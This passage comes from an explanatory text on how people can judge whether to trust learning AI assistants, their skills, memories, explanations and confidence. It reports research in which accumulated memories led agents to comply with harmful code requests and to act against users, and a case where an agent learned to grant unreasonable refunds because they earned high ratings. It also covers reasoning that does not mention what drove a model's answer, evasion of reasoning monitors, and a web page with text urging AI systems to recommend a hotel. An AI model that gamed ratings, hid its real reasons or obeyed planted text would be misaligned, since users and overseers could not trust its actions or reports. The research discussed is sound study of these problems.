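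Experts make errors of omission too. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants on 87 professional tasks, with and without skills that people had selected and reviewed. The skills helped on average but lowered the success rate on 13 tasks. Li and colleagues compared runs on some of these 13 and found that the skill typically prescribed a single "correct" procedure, without saying when it stopped applying or offering a simpler alternative. A user checking a written behaviour should therefore look first for exceptions its author didn't mention.

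#### Counting the rules that fit a demonstration

A single demonstration can fit more than one rule, as Turvy's "88" did, and often fits many. *Characterizing PBD Systems*, a chapter by Cypher, Kosbie and Maulsby in a 1993 book on programming by demonstration, gives the example of a user drawing an arch whose last pillar is 40 pixels wide. The chapter lists six ways a program could record this width, including "40 pixels", a third of the pillar's height, and the width of the first pillar. All six are true of this arch, but they would produce different results for a taller one.

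A made-up case shows how quickly the possibilities multiply. A user drags a message into a folder called Travel, and the assistant notes five features of it. The message is from Anna, mentions Lisbon, has an attachment, arrived on a weekday, and went to the user alone. Suppose the assistant considers only *conjunctive* rules, which require some set of features to be present together, such as "from Anna and mentions Lisbon". Each of the five features is either in the rule or not, so the number of rules that fit the example is

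2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2⁵ = 32.

One of the 32 has no conditions at all and would file every message under Travel.

The user then files a second message. This one is also from Anna, mentions Lisbon and has an attachment, but it arrived on a Sunday and went to several people. That eliminates every rule that requires a weekday or a single recipient, leaving the 2³ = 8 rules that use only the three shared features. In general, if all the demonstrated cases share *k* features, 2ᵏ rules remain. A second message with all five features of the first would have left the count at 32, so repeating nearly the same demonstration teaches the assistant very little.

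The eight rules give the same result for any new message that has all three features. Four of them would file a message that is from Anna and mentions Lisbon but has no attachment, and the other four would not. This is a good case for the user to try, because either result eliminates half the rules.

Eight is a small number only because the assistant considered few kinds of rule. The five features can occur in 32 different combinations. If rules could also contain "or" and "not", a rule could tell the assistant to file or ignore each combination independently, and there would be 2³² possible rules. The two demonstrations show what to do for two of the 32 combinations, which leaves 2³⁰ rules, or more than a billion. An assistant can choose among these only by using built-in preferences, which are guesses about the user. The true rule may also depend on something the assistant never noted,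 such as which trips the user's employer pays for.

The demonstration itself can be misleading. Cypher and colleagues describe a user who wants to show a program how to make text bold and italic. If the sample text is already bold, the user applies only the italics, so the demonstration leaves out the bold step. Users also find it hard to demonstrate a negative condition, such as choosing an object because it was *not* red.

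#### Habits that accumulate

An assistant that learns from ordinary use has to generalise in the same way, but from examples nobody selected for the purpose. If the user moved every Thursday meeting in the spring for a course of physiotherapy, the assistant may keep moving Thursday meetings in the summer.

The assistant's behaviour also keeps changing. Hall points out that adding knowledge to an assistant, or correcting a fault in it, can change what it does and so undermine trust based on past experience. This limits the argument for independence, because a check covers only behaviour at the time, and what the assistant learns later may make the check out of date.

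*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the word *misevolution* for cases in which an agent's changes to itself have unintended and possibly harmful results. In one experiment, an agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of software repair tasks three times and wrote down the strategies it had found. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without these notes, leaving the model itself unchanged. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced what the attacker wanted rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

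In a further experiment, Shao and colleagues tested how models handle conflicts between what had worked before and what the user needed. They wrote 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of earlier actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. None of the seven models acted against the interests of the user or the business without the histories, but with them, leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so in more than 60% of cases. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered someone who had been shot reassurance and breathing exercises, which had earned good feedback before.

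These figures don't show how often memory misleads an assistant in normal use. The researchers wrote the histories by hand to see whether models would follow a misleading pattern, and newer models may do better. A simulation in which the history built up by itself gives a better idea of the process. A customer-service agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it on ten fixed requests every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed, so a user who had checked the agent at round 50 would have had no warning. The logs showed that shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. This was one scenario with one model, but it shows that a single event can be enough to make an agent unsafe.

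Shao and colleagues also tried telling agents that their memories were "for reference only" and that they must decide for themselves. The coding agent's refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, still far below its original level. In the 40 cases, the average rate of unsafe actions fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. So a user can't rely on such an instruction to undo what an assistant has learned. Looking at what the assistant has been treating as success is more useful, as is checking again after an unusual episode.

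#### Other people's purposes

A shared behaviour may work correctly for the person who made it but not for someone else. For example, a skill for filing expense claims might charge every dinner to the client because that is the policy at its author's firm. Someone at another firm could read the skill, find no mistake, and still submit false claims by using it. The author's testing will not reveal this problem, because the skill is correct for the author's own firm.

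The same mismatch can occur when an assistant reuses its own work. In an example from Shao and colleagues, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details such as names and phone numbers from customer records, and later applied it to medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which someone could use to identify the patients. Anyone relying on a reused behaviour should therefore ask what it was made for, as well as whether it works.

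A malicious author poses a different problem, because they want the fault to survive checking. Shao and colleagues note that harmful code may stay dormant during initial tests and act only when it receives a particular input. A varied set of trials will find some of the accidental faults that arise on the other routes, but it may find none of those designed to escape it.

### Skills written by people and by models

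People and models can write skills in the same format, so their skills are directly comparable. Li and colleagues tested skills on 87 tasks, each with a program that checks the result. Across 18 combinations of model and surrounding software, skills curated by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

With three of these combinations, they also had the model write its own skills. In one session, the model studied the task and wrote a skill without solving the task. In a fresh session, the model then attempted the task with only that skill to help. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) later ran a similar comparison with a newer model on 83 tasks from the benchmark. The comparison also included skills that a model had written, tested and revised.

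| Success rate (%) | No skill | Model's own skill | Curated by people | Written by a model, then tested and reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 (Li and colleagues) | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 | |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 (Li and colleagues) | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 | |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro (Li and colleagues) | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 | |
| Codex, GPT-6 Luna (Tao and colleagues) | 45.5 | 42.9 | 56.4 | 60.7 |

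In all four comparisons, models did worse with skills they had just written for themselves than with no skills. Li and colleagues examined a small number of runs and found causes other than models being unable to write down what they need to know. In ten of twelve runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the model never opened the skill. With Claude Code, writing the skill could displace work on the task. In one run, the model produced a correct file during the writing stage but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task.

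Some of the skills were wrong, though. One stated firmly that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres, and the model using it calculated a mass off by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill for this task warned against that assumption. But ten days after these runs, the benchmark's checking program was changed to also accept the millimetre reading, so the task was probably ambiguous. The size of the effect also varies with the set-up. On an earlier version of the benchmark, summarised in *SoK* (2026), self-written skills lowered performance by only 1.3 percentage points on average.

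The results for curated skills are somewhat generous because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the best quarter of those available. Li and colleagues gave these skills an average quality score of 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that performance dropped substantially, even with the curated skills available, when the assistant had to decide whether to use them and pick them out from distracting ones. Someone who downloads a skill at random should expect a smaller gain than the benchmark average.

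The last column of the table is the most informative about origin. In the procedure that Tao and colleagues tested, a model runs a draft skill, studies where it fails, and produces up to four revised versions. A separate session, which doesn't see the first one's reasoning, reviews each version and can reject it. The resulting skills scored about four points higher than the curated ones, about fifteen higher than using no skill, and about eighteen higher than skills the model wrote without testing. Skills written by people were still clearly better in finance and cybersecurity. The procedure depends on a program that can check whether a task succeeded, and nobody has one that can check whether a reply to a friend struck the right tone.

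A model wrote both the best and the worst skills in this comparison, so knowing only that a model wrote a skill is little use as a warning. If nobody has tried the skill either, that is a good reason for caution. Reliabilist philosophers face a similar difficulty, known as the *generality problem*. The process that produced a belief can be described broadly or narrowly, and its reliability depends on which description one chooses. For a user, the best description is usually the narrowest one for which there is evidence, and it should include any checks already done.

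### What origin is worth

Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, holds that trust "cannot be inferred from origin alone", and the results for model-written skills support this. Origin can still give the user a starting estimate, which matters most when the available check is weak. Suppose 10 in every 100 skills from a careful author have a serious fault, compared with 40 in every 100 from unknown authors. A check catches 80% of the faulty skills and passes all the good ones. For the careful author, 90 good skills and 2 faulty ones pass, so about 2% of the passing skills are faulty. For the unknown authors, 60 good skills and 8 faulty ones pass, so about 12% are faulty, which is about five times the careful author's rate.

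If the check caught 99% of faulty skills, the remaining risk would be about 0.1% for the careful author and 0.7% for the unknown ones, and most users could ignore the difference. Both figures depend on the check working equally well on both groups. If some unknown authors design their skills to get past it, origin matters more.

Knowing where the knowledge came from also helps the user decide what to look for, which can make a check much more effective. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn them into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of the samples. Shao and colleagues then told the agents to assess first whether a project was safe, and to refuse if it was not. The same model now refused 69%, and another went from 2.7% to 68.5%, though nearly a third of the samples still got through.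 The agents could have found much of the malicious code earlier, but did not look for it until they were told to treat the projects as possibly unsafe.

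## Reading what the assistant has learned and hearing its reasons

A user can look at a behaviour itself instead of judging it by its origin. Suppose a calendar assistant declines an invitation for Friday at three. The user may find the line "keeps Friday afternoons free for writing" in the assistant's memory. Asked why it declined, the assistant may answer that the meeting clashed with writing time, and add that it was 90% sure. The stored line, the reason and the stated confidence could each be misleading.

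Stored knowledge is evidence of correctness if it includes everything that matters to the decision, the assistant acts on it, and the user would notice a mistake in it. A reason is evidence if the assistant would have found it harder to give a good one for a wrong action. This can be true because the reason describes what led to the action, or because it points to something the user can check, such as the clash in the calendar. Stated confidence is evidence if it tends to be higher when the assistant is right than when it is wrong.

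### Programs that users could read

Eager, the program that learned repetitive tasks by watching, highlighted its next prediction but, like many programs of its kind, never displayed the rule it had learned. Modugno, Corbett and Myers (1995) point out in *Evaluating Program Representation in a Demonstrational Visual Shell* that without some representation of the inferred program, users cannot verify, review or change what the system has inferred.

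In *SmallStar*, Halbert describes an early system that did display its programs. He built it between 1980 and 1984 as a simulation of the Xerox Star, the office computer that introduced desktop icons. A user pressed Start Recording and did the task by hand, and SmallStar wrote out each step in something close to English, with small pictures for documents and folders.

The steps alone do not show which rule the user had in mind. In Halbert's example, a user who deletes the files A.BAS and A1.BAS may have meant every file ending in ".BAS" or everything beginning with "A". Halbert chose to let the user specify the rule rather than have SmallStar guess. SmallStar gave every item a default description (icons, for instance, were always described by name), which the user could change by opening a sheet. If someone recorded moving a document called "Treaty" out of a folder called "Negotiations",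 the program would look for a document of that name next time. A user who had meant "the first document in the folder" could select that instead, and the written program changed to match.

SmallStar therefore displayed the steps and the generalisation, which is the part most likely to be wrong. But the sheet offered only a fixed menu, so users couldn't express their real reason if it wasn't listed. Halbert tried the system informally with five people, who usually managed to record a task, sometimes with a little coaching.

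Pursuit, which Modugno, Corbett and Myers built at Carnegie Mellon University, made inferences and displayed the program as it grew during the demonstration. They designed two ways of showing the program. One resembled a comic strip, where changes in the pictures of the files showed what each operation did. The other was a list of commands with file icons in them. Both could express exactly the same programs, and users built the programs with the same actions in each.

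One of their sample programs copies every file ending in ".tex" in a folder called "papers". If a copy fails because a file with that name already exists, the program deletes the old file and tries again. Someone who reads the program can see the deletion before it ever happens and ask whether the old file is worth keeping, while someone who only watched it run might see nothing but successful copies for months. The main advantage of reading over watching is that it can cover cases that haven't come up yet.

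Modugno and colleagues tested the two displays on sixteen people who had never programmed, each randomly assigned to one display. In one part, participants built programs for four tasks, two simple and two containing both a loop and a condition. The comic-strip group was twice as accurate. In another part, participants saw fourteen task descriptions, each with a program, and decided whether the program was correct or had a bug. Everyone did well, but the comic-strip group was better on complex programs and the text group was faster. In a third part, participants picked which of four programs carried out a given task, and the groups showed no reliable difference.

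The bug-finding exercise is the closest to what a user does when checking an assistant. It suggests that people with no training can read a learned program if the display suits them. With sixteen participants, however, the comic strip's advantage on complex programs is uncertain, because the reported figure passes the usual significance threshold only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance which group will do better. Participants were also verifying the program against a written description of the task. A user at home usually has no such description and has to recognise, while reading, that the program isn't what they want.

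### Text that a model reads

Assistants now store much of what they learn in ordinary sentences. ChatGPT lets users read its saved memories and delete them one at a time, and anyone can open the main file of a skill in a text editor. This should help users check what an assistant has learned. *Hints Help Finding and Fixing Bugs Differently* (2024) unexpectedly found that people looking for faults in programs were more accurate when the programs were shown as natural-language text than when they were shown in Python. Finding such faults matters more as AI tools take over the writing of programs. In *Design opportunities for the psychology of programming after AI*, Lewis (2025) argues that researchers who have studied how people write programs should now study how people evaluate them, including how non-programmers can tell whether a program does what they want.

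Reading an assistant's memories works best when they state plain facts. Suppose an assistant books a dinner for a user's vegetarian guest and stores "the user is vegetarian". The user will quickly see that this is false and delete it. A memory such as "the user prefers short replies" is harder to check, because the user can agree that it is true without knowing whether the assistant will now write only two lines to a colleague whose father has died.

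That uncertainty comes from the way a language model uses text. In Pursuit, the program on the screen was also the program that ran. If P is the program, then

action = P(situation),

and a reader who understands P can work out what will happen. For an assistant built on a language model, the stored text is only one of several inputs:

action = M(text, situation, everything else in view),

where M is the model. The user can read the text, but not M. A company can also replace M with a newer model overnight, and the text in the user's files will look the same as before while the assistant acts differently. Even the same model can respond differently to the same text on two occasions, since most assistants choose their words partly at random.

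Evidence shows that a model's actions don't always match the text of its skills. The model may never open the text, as Li and colleagues saw with self-written skills, or it may have the text in view and not follow it. Adding another instruction doesn't reliably fix this, as Shao and colleagues found when they told agents to treat their memories as "for reference only".

How well a user can check an assistant's behaviour by reading an instruction depends on how much the wording leaves open. "Decline meetings that aren't important" is easy to read and agree with, but it determines almost nothing. "Decline meetings without an agenda, unless my manager sent the invitation" leaves much less to the model. A user can test an instruction by imagining giving it to two sensible strangers. If the strangers might reasonably do different things, the text doesn't determine what the assistant will do, whatever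 the user had in mind when approving it.

Scripts inside a skill have the opposite problem. The computer runs a script exactly as written, so someone who can read code can work out what it will do, just as with a Pursuit program, but most users can't read code. They often can't understand the part of a skill that binds the assistant, which also limits what they can learn by reading a stranger's skill before installing it.

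Reading what the assistant has learned is still useful, because finding a false memory gives the user a strong reason to expect mistakes. A list of true memories is only weak evidence that the assistant will act correctly, since it may not use them, or may use them in a case where the user would not.

### Asking CALO why

CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes) was an office assistant that 22 organisations developed in the 2000s with funding from DARPA, the American defence research agency. People wrote some of its procedures, and it learned others partly or completely. In *Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants That Learn*, McGuinness, Glass and colleagues describe ICEE (Integrated Cognitive Explanation Environment), a system that let users question CALO about what it was doing.

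In their example, CALO is buying a laptop for its user. The procedure has three steps: get three quotes from different sources, get an approval form signed, and send a requisition to the purchasing department. The user sees that CALO is working on the approval and asks why. ICEE then produces an answer as follows:

1. A dispatcher identifies the type of question, here one about the motive for a task, and passes it to the component that explains tasks.
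2. This component queries SPARK, the program that runs CALO's procedures. It asks what SPARK currently intends to do, which procedure led to each intention, and which conditions were satisfied before the procedure started.
3. It stores the results in a database, in a format that would also suit other task-running programs.
4. From the database, ICEE builds a justification in the form of a proof. The conclusion is that the task is now under way, and it has three supports. *Relevance* means that the task serves a larger goal the user already knows about and accepts. *Applicability* means that the conditions for starting the task were met when it started. *Termination* concerns whether some condition for ending it is still unmet.
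5. ICEE selects the part of the proof that fits the question and puts it into a sentence, for example that CALO is trying to buy a laptop and that getting approval is one subgoal in the process. It also suggests further questions, such as why the step isn't finished or what sources CALO used.

The applicability part would show the user that CALO had its three quotes before it asked for approval. ICEE takes this from SPARK's record of what it did, so the explanation is tied to the cause of the action, and ICEE can't report a condition that SPARK never checked unless the recording is faulty.

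ICEE can explain an action truthfully even when the action was wrong. If someone had taught CALO an out-of-date procedure in which every laptop needs a signature, ICEE would truthfully explain that the approval is a step in buying a laptop. To find the mistake, the user would have to question the procedure. ICEE helps with this by answering questions about *provenance*, the record of who made a piece of knowledge, from what, and how it has changed since. A user who learns that the procedure dates from before the company's last change of policy has a good reason to check it.

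To find out what users wanted to ask, McGuinness and colleagues studied ten people at SRI International, a research institute that was developing parts of CALO. The ten varied widely in age, background and experience with the system. Each used CALO for various tasks over about two weeks, then took part in a scripted interview with both open and ranking questions. Most were wary of the system because they couldn't see how it reached its results. Even when a result looked reasonable, they tried to verify it, in case it rested on a chance event or unsuitable information. Many also said they didn't know what sources CALO had used.

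*Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents* (Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton, 2008), the full account of the study, identifies eight themes that affected trust: the general usability of a complex prototype, the feeling of being ignored, whether the system's questions suited the context, how detailed its feedback was, transparency, provenance, how well it managed users' expectations, and the balance between its autonomy and the user's ability to verify its work. Glass and colleagues conclude that explanations could address most of the concerns users raised.

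The interviews are good evidence about what makes people uneasy, but they don't test whether explanations improve people's judgements, which would require comparing users' trust with CALO's actual mistakes. The participants also knew beforehand that the interviews would be about trust and understanding, which may have made them more suspicious than usual. Users said that if they knew the source of a result, they could trust it with little or no further verification. That would be a mistake unless the source was good and CALO had used it correctly.

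### Explanations, sources and wrong answers

Researchers have since run controlled experiments, mostly with language models that answer questions, on whether explanations help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched sixteen people think aloud while using ChatGPT on questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants tended to rely more on answers with a fuller explanation, looked for sources, and became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself.

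The main experiment had 308 participants, who answered difficult factual questions with the help of an imaginary model called Theta. Kim and colleagues prepared Theta's responses in advance from the output of real systems, so that they could separately control whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. Every participant saw all eight combinations.

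Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. If the explanations had made errors easy to spot, people should have relied less on the wrong answers.

Sources had a more useful effect, increasing reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reducing reliance on wrong ones. A distinction in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) may account for the difference. The paper divides remedies for overreliance into those that get users to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the AI system and its reliability. A link to a source takes the user to evidence from outside the model, while an explanation on its own is more text from the model that may have made the mistake.

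A link can do this only if the user opens it and the page supports the answer. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rarely clicked on the links in AI search results. They also cite evaluations showing that AI search engines often give inaccurate sources and that ChatGPT has invented sources. A user who treats the presence of links as a sign of quality is again trusting the answer because of how it is presented.

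Contradictions within an explanation also made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. But wrong answers often come with explanations that have no contradictions. Only three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contained one, so a user can conclude little from not finding any. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right, its explanations of right answers are always consistent, and a quarter of its explanations of wrong answers contradict themselves. A reader who spots every contradiction rejects 5 of the 20 wrong answers. Of the remaining 95 answers, 80 are right, so careful reading raises the share of right answers only from 80% to about 84%, and the reader still accepts 15 of the 20 wrong answers.

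Longer accounts of a model's reasoning don't seem to solve the problem. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged whether eight AI answers were correct. Some saw a *reasoning trace*, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer, and others saw a summary of one. Those who saw traces judged 64.5% of the answers correct, and their rate of "false trust", or accepting wrong answers, was 41.9%. With summaries, the figures were 58.5% and 43.6%. The paper reports that both traces and explanations written after the fact persuaded people to believe more answers. Each group had only 25 people, so the gap between traces and summaries means little. Participants earned a 25-cent bonus for every correct judgement, so lack of effort probably doesn't fully explain the result.

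Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found a different result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies, a total of 731 participants tried to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The studies found that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to follow.

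The two sets of results are compatible. A participant can compare a suggested route with the maze on the screen and see where it runs into a wall. A paragraph about Olympic history contains nothing that the reader can compare with the facts unless they already know them or open a source. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, draw the general conclusion that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the result, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation looks like. (Weld is one of the two researchers who designed the cautious softbot.)

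An assistant's reasons are more useful to someone who has delegated a task when that person can check them. If the assistant says, "I archived this message because it came from the newsletter you unsubscribed from in March," the user can look that up in a few seconds. "I archived this message because it seemed low-priority" is less useful because the assistant could say it about a mistake as easily as about a correct decision.

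### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

ICEE took its explanations from a record of what SPARK had done. A language model has no comparable record, and when a user asks for its reasons, it generates more text by the same process that generated the answer. Kim and colleagues therefore define an explanation as an account of why an answer is correct, which may not be why the model gave it.

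Researchers use the word *faithfulness* for this problem, though not always in the same sense. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) says that faithfulness usually means that a chain of reasoning reliably supports the model's output. A stricter sense requires the reasoning to reflect what caused the output. An account can meet the first standard but not the second. For example, someone who hires a friend's son because of the friendship might then write a sound memo about his qualifications, giving reasons that support the decision but didn't cause it.

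Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested the stricter sense in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

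Newer models have since replaced both of these, and the hints were easy to use without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, argue that this ease matters. They distinguish written reasoning that rationalises an answer from written reasoning that a model needs to reach one. A model can use a hint about a professor without mentioning it, but it may be unable to solve a long problem without working through it in text, and that text is more likely to reveal what it is doing. On this argument, a user has better grounds for believing an assistant's written reasoning about a complicated itinerary than its one-line reason for picking a restaurant.

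A common reply to the objection is that faithfulness doesn't matter if the user can check the result. A mathematical proof is valid or invalid regardless of how its author found it. Similarly, if an assistant says a hotel costs $140 and is five minutes from the station, the user can confirm both facts and book it, whatever happened inside the model.

The reply works for some purposes but not others. Suppose the assistant chose this hotel because the booking site's page contained text urging AI systems to recommend it. The price and distance would still be accurate, and checking them wouldn't reveal that a better hotel was available for $110. When an assistant chooses among many options, it can give only accurate reasons and still leave out the real one.

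Checking one result also doesn't help the user much in predicting the next. Someone who asks why an assistant moved a meeting often wants to know what it will do with other meetings. If the stated reason is the one the assistant acted on, they can predict that it will treat similar meetings the same way. If it isn't, the explanation can still help them judge whether this move was acceptable, but it can mislead them about how the assistant will handle other meetings.

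### How often assistants guess

A user who can't check a result may still want to know how sure the assistant is. Maes and Kozierok's mail clerk calculated its confidence from its stored cases, using a fixed formula. When a language model writes "I'm certain that", the phrase is part of the generated text and may not match the probability the model internally assigns to its answer. The tone may not match the quality of the reasoning either. *Critical or Compliant?* shows that changing a few expressions can make the same flawed reasoning sound more or less confident.

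The simplest way for an assistant to express low confidence is to decline to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, measures how often models do this with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. In October 2026 it released a new version, removing questions that were public or had become too easy and revising those that were ambiguous or contained mistakes. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the test measures the share it answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The company calls this the hallucination rate, but it is easier to think of as a guessing rate.

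The rates differ widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

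A guessing rate doesn't directly tell a user how far to believe an answer, because it leaves out the questions that the model got right. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. It guessed on 11% of the other 42, which makes about 5 wrong answers in 100. For Claude Opus 5.5, the number of right answers has to be worked out from the overall score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its score was 48. If *a* is the percentage it got right, it guessed wrongly on half of the rest, so

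*a* − 0.5 × (100 − *a*) = 48,

which gives *a* ≈ 65. Rounded to whole numbers, 100 questions would turn out like this:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Did not guess | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave the most correct answers of the three models, but any given answer from it was the least likely to be right. When either Gemini model answers, that is fairly good evidence that the answer is right, because both usually declined questions they couldn't answer correctly.

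Which model suits a user better depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a correct answer saves five minutes and a wrong one wastes forty-five. If *p* is the probability that an answer is right, acting on it without checking pays off on average when

5*p* > 45(1 − *p*),

that is, when *p* is above 0.9. On these figures the Gemini models pass and Claude Opus 5.5 does not. If the user can check an answer in a few seconds, however, a wrong guess costs very little, and the model that produces 65 right answers is more useful than the one that produces 48.

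The rates can also change quickly from one model to the next. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a guessing rate of 51%, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra, although only Claude Fable 5.2 answered a larger share of questions correctly. Someone who has spent several months learning how much to trust an assistant's answers may have to start again after an update.

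An assistant's willingness to decline questions doesn't remove every reason to doubt its answers, either. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one of the company's coding tests. Artificial Analysis found that this was because the model was more likely to leave out key facts. Such omissions are hard to notice because an incomplete answer contains no false statement to catch and looks much like a complete one.

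All these figures come from factual questions, with the models set to think hard before answering. An assistant can also lack knowledge about its user. If the user asks it to send the contract to Sam and the address book lists two Sams, general knowledge won't settle which one the user means. A model that admits it doesn't know an obscure date may also be more likely to ask which Sam, but AA-Omniscience doesn't test that.

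## Track record and tests

Many users watch what an assistant does and give it more work if it seems to get things right, without ever reading its rules or asking for its reasons. A good record is evidence of correctness, and a user can calculate how strong that evidence is.

### Watching before handing over

Pattie Maes expected people to come to trust her agents gradually. With the calendar agent she built with Robyn Kozierok, users began by answering every meeting invitation themselves. Once the agent had enough examples to predict a user's response, it showed its prediction, its confidence and, on request, similar earlier cases. In *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (1992), Kozierok and Maes expected most users to hand over only part of the work at that point. A user might let the agent answer alone only if the meeting was some time away and the agent's confidence was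 above the "do-it" threshold, which was usually higher than the "tell-me" threshold for making suggestions. The agent could then list what it had done alone, and the user could tell it not to do something again.

The agent calculated its confidence from the *N* most similar past cases, where *N* was usually five:

confidence = (1 − (*d*₁ / *n*₁) / (*d*₂ / *n*₂)) × (*n*₁ + *n*₂) / *N*

Here *n*₁ is the number of sufficiently similar cases where the user took the predicted action, and *d*₁ is the distance to the nearest of them. The terms *n*₂ and *d*₂ are the same quantities for cases where the user did something else. A negative result counts as zero.

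Suppose the agent predicts that the user will accept an invitation. The user accepted in four of the five nearest cases, the closest at distance 2, and declined in the fifth, at distance 6. The confidence is (1 − (2/4)/6) × 5/5, or about 0.92. A more unusual invitation might have only two cases near enough to count, an acceptance at distance 10 and a refusal at distance 11. The confidence is then (1 − 10/11) × 2/5, or about 0.04. With a "do-it" threshold of 0.8 and a "tell-me" threshold of 0.3, the agent would answer the first invitation by itself and offer no suggestion about the second.

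To test several months of scheduling quickly, Kozierok and Maes invented a professor, her director and six students, with timetables, preferred hours and reasons to meet. The agents learned to make mostly correct predictions. They had high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all the wrong ones. Maes and Kozierok suggested showing users a plot of right and wrong predictions at each confidence level to help them choose sensible confidence thresholds. Such a plot helps users see distinctions that people miss when they judge results by eye.

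However, the invented people behaved more consistently than real ones, and Maes and Kozierok expected agents to take longer to learn from real users. The plot can also mislead. If a user sets the "do-it" threshold just above the agent's most confident mistake so far, the record above the threshold is perfect only because of where the user set it, and the next mistake may still fall above it.

Maes's separate thresholds for each kind of action are similar to recent advice about coding agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, recommends letting agents take low-risk actions automatically, requiring approval for risky ones, and prohibiting some actions altogether. These rules depend on the kind of action, whereas Maes's thresholds also took account of how closely the case resembled earlier ones.

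### Hall's two objections

Hall calls Maes's approach informal testing. He first objects that however long users watch an assistant, they have no rigorous basis for predicting what it will do in cases they haven't seen. They generalise from examples, just as the assistant does, and can make the same kind of mistake.

His second objection is that the assistant may change after the user has come to trust it. Maes's own calendar agent, for example, was designed to recalculate overnight how much each feature of a meeting mattered, so it could answer the same invitation differently on Monday and Tuesday. Her agents also deleted their oldest examples when memory was full, so they could forget how to handle an annual event before it recurred.

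Maes could reply that employers also learn to trust human assistants by watching them, without any rigorous basis. But an employer can usually assume that a new secretary knows what a funeral is and would not schedule a sales call during one. Maes's agents started with very little background knowledge. Language models have far more, but their mistakes are still hard to predict from the mistakes people make.

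### What a clean record supports

Statistics can partly answer Hall's first objection. Under certain assumptions, it can provide an upper bound on how often the assistant fails, but it can't show what the assistant will do in a particular new case.

Suppose an assistant fails in a proportion *p* of cases. The probability that it gets through *n* independent cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 10%, the probability of 50 clean runs would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a user who has seen 50 clean runs has good reason to doubt that the rate is that high. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest remaining rate satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

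*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. For more than about 30 runs it is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Approximation, 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Doctors use the same rule. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure. They credit the rule to the statistician Hanley, whose 1983 paper on it is titled *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

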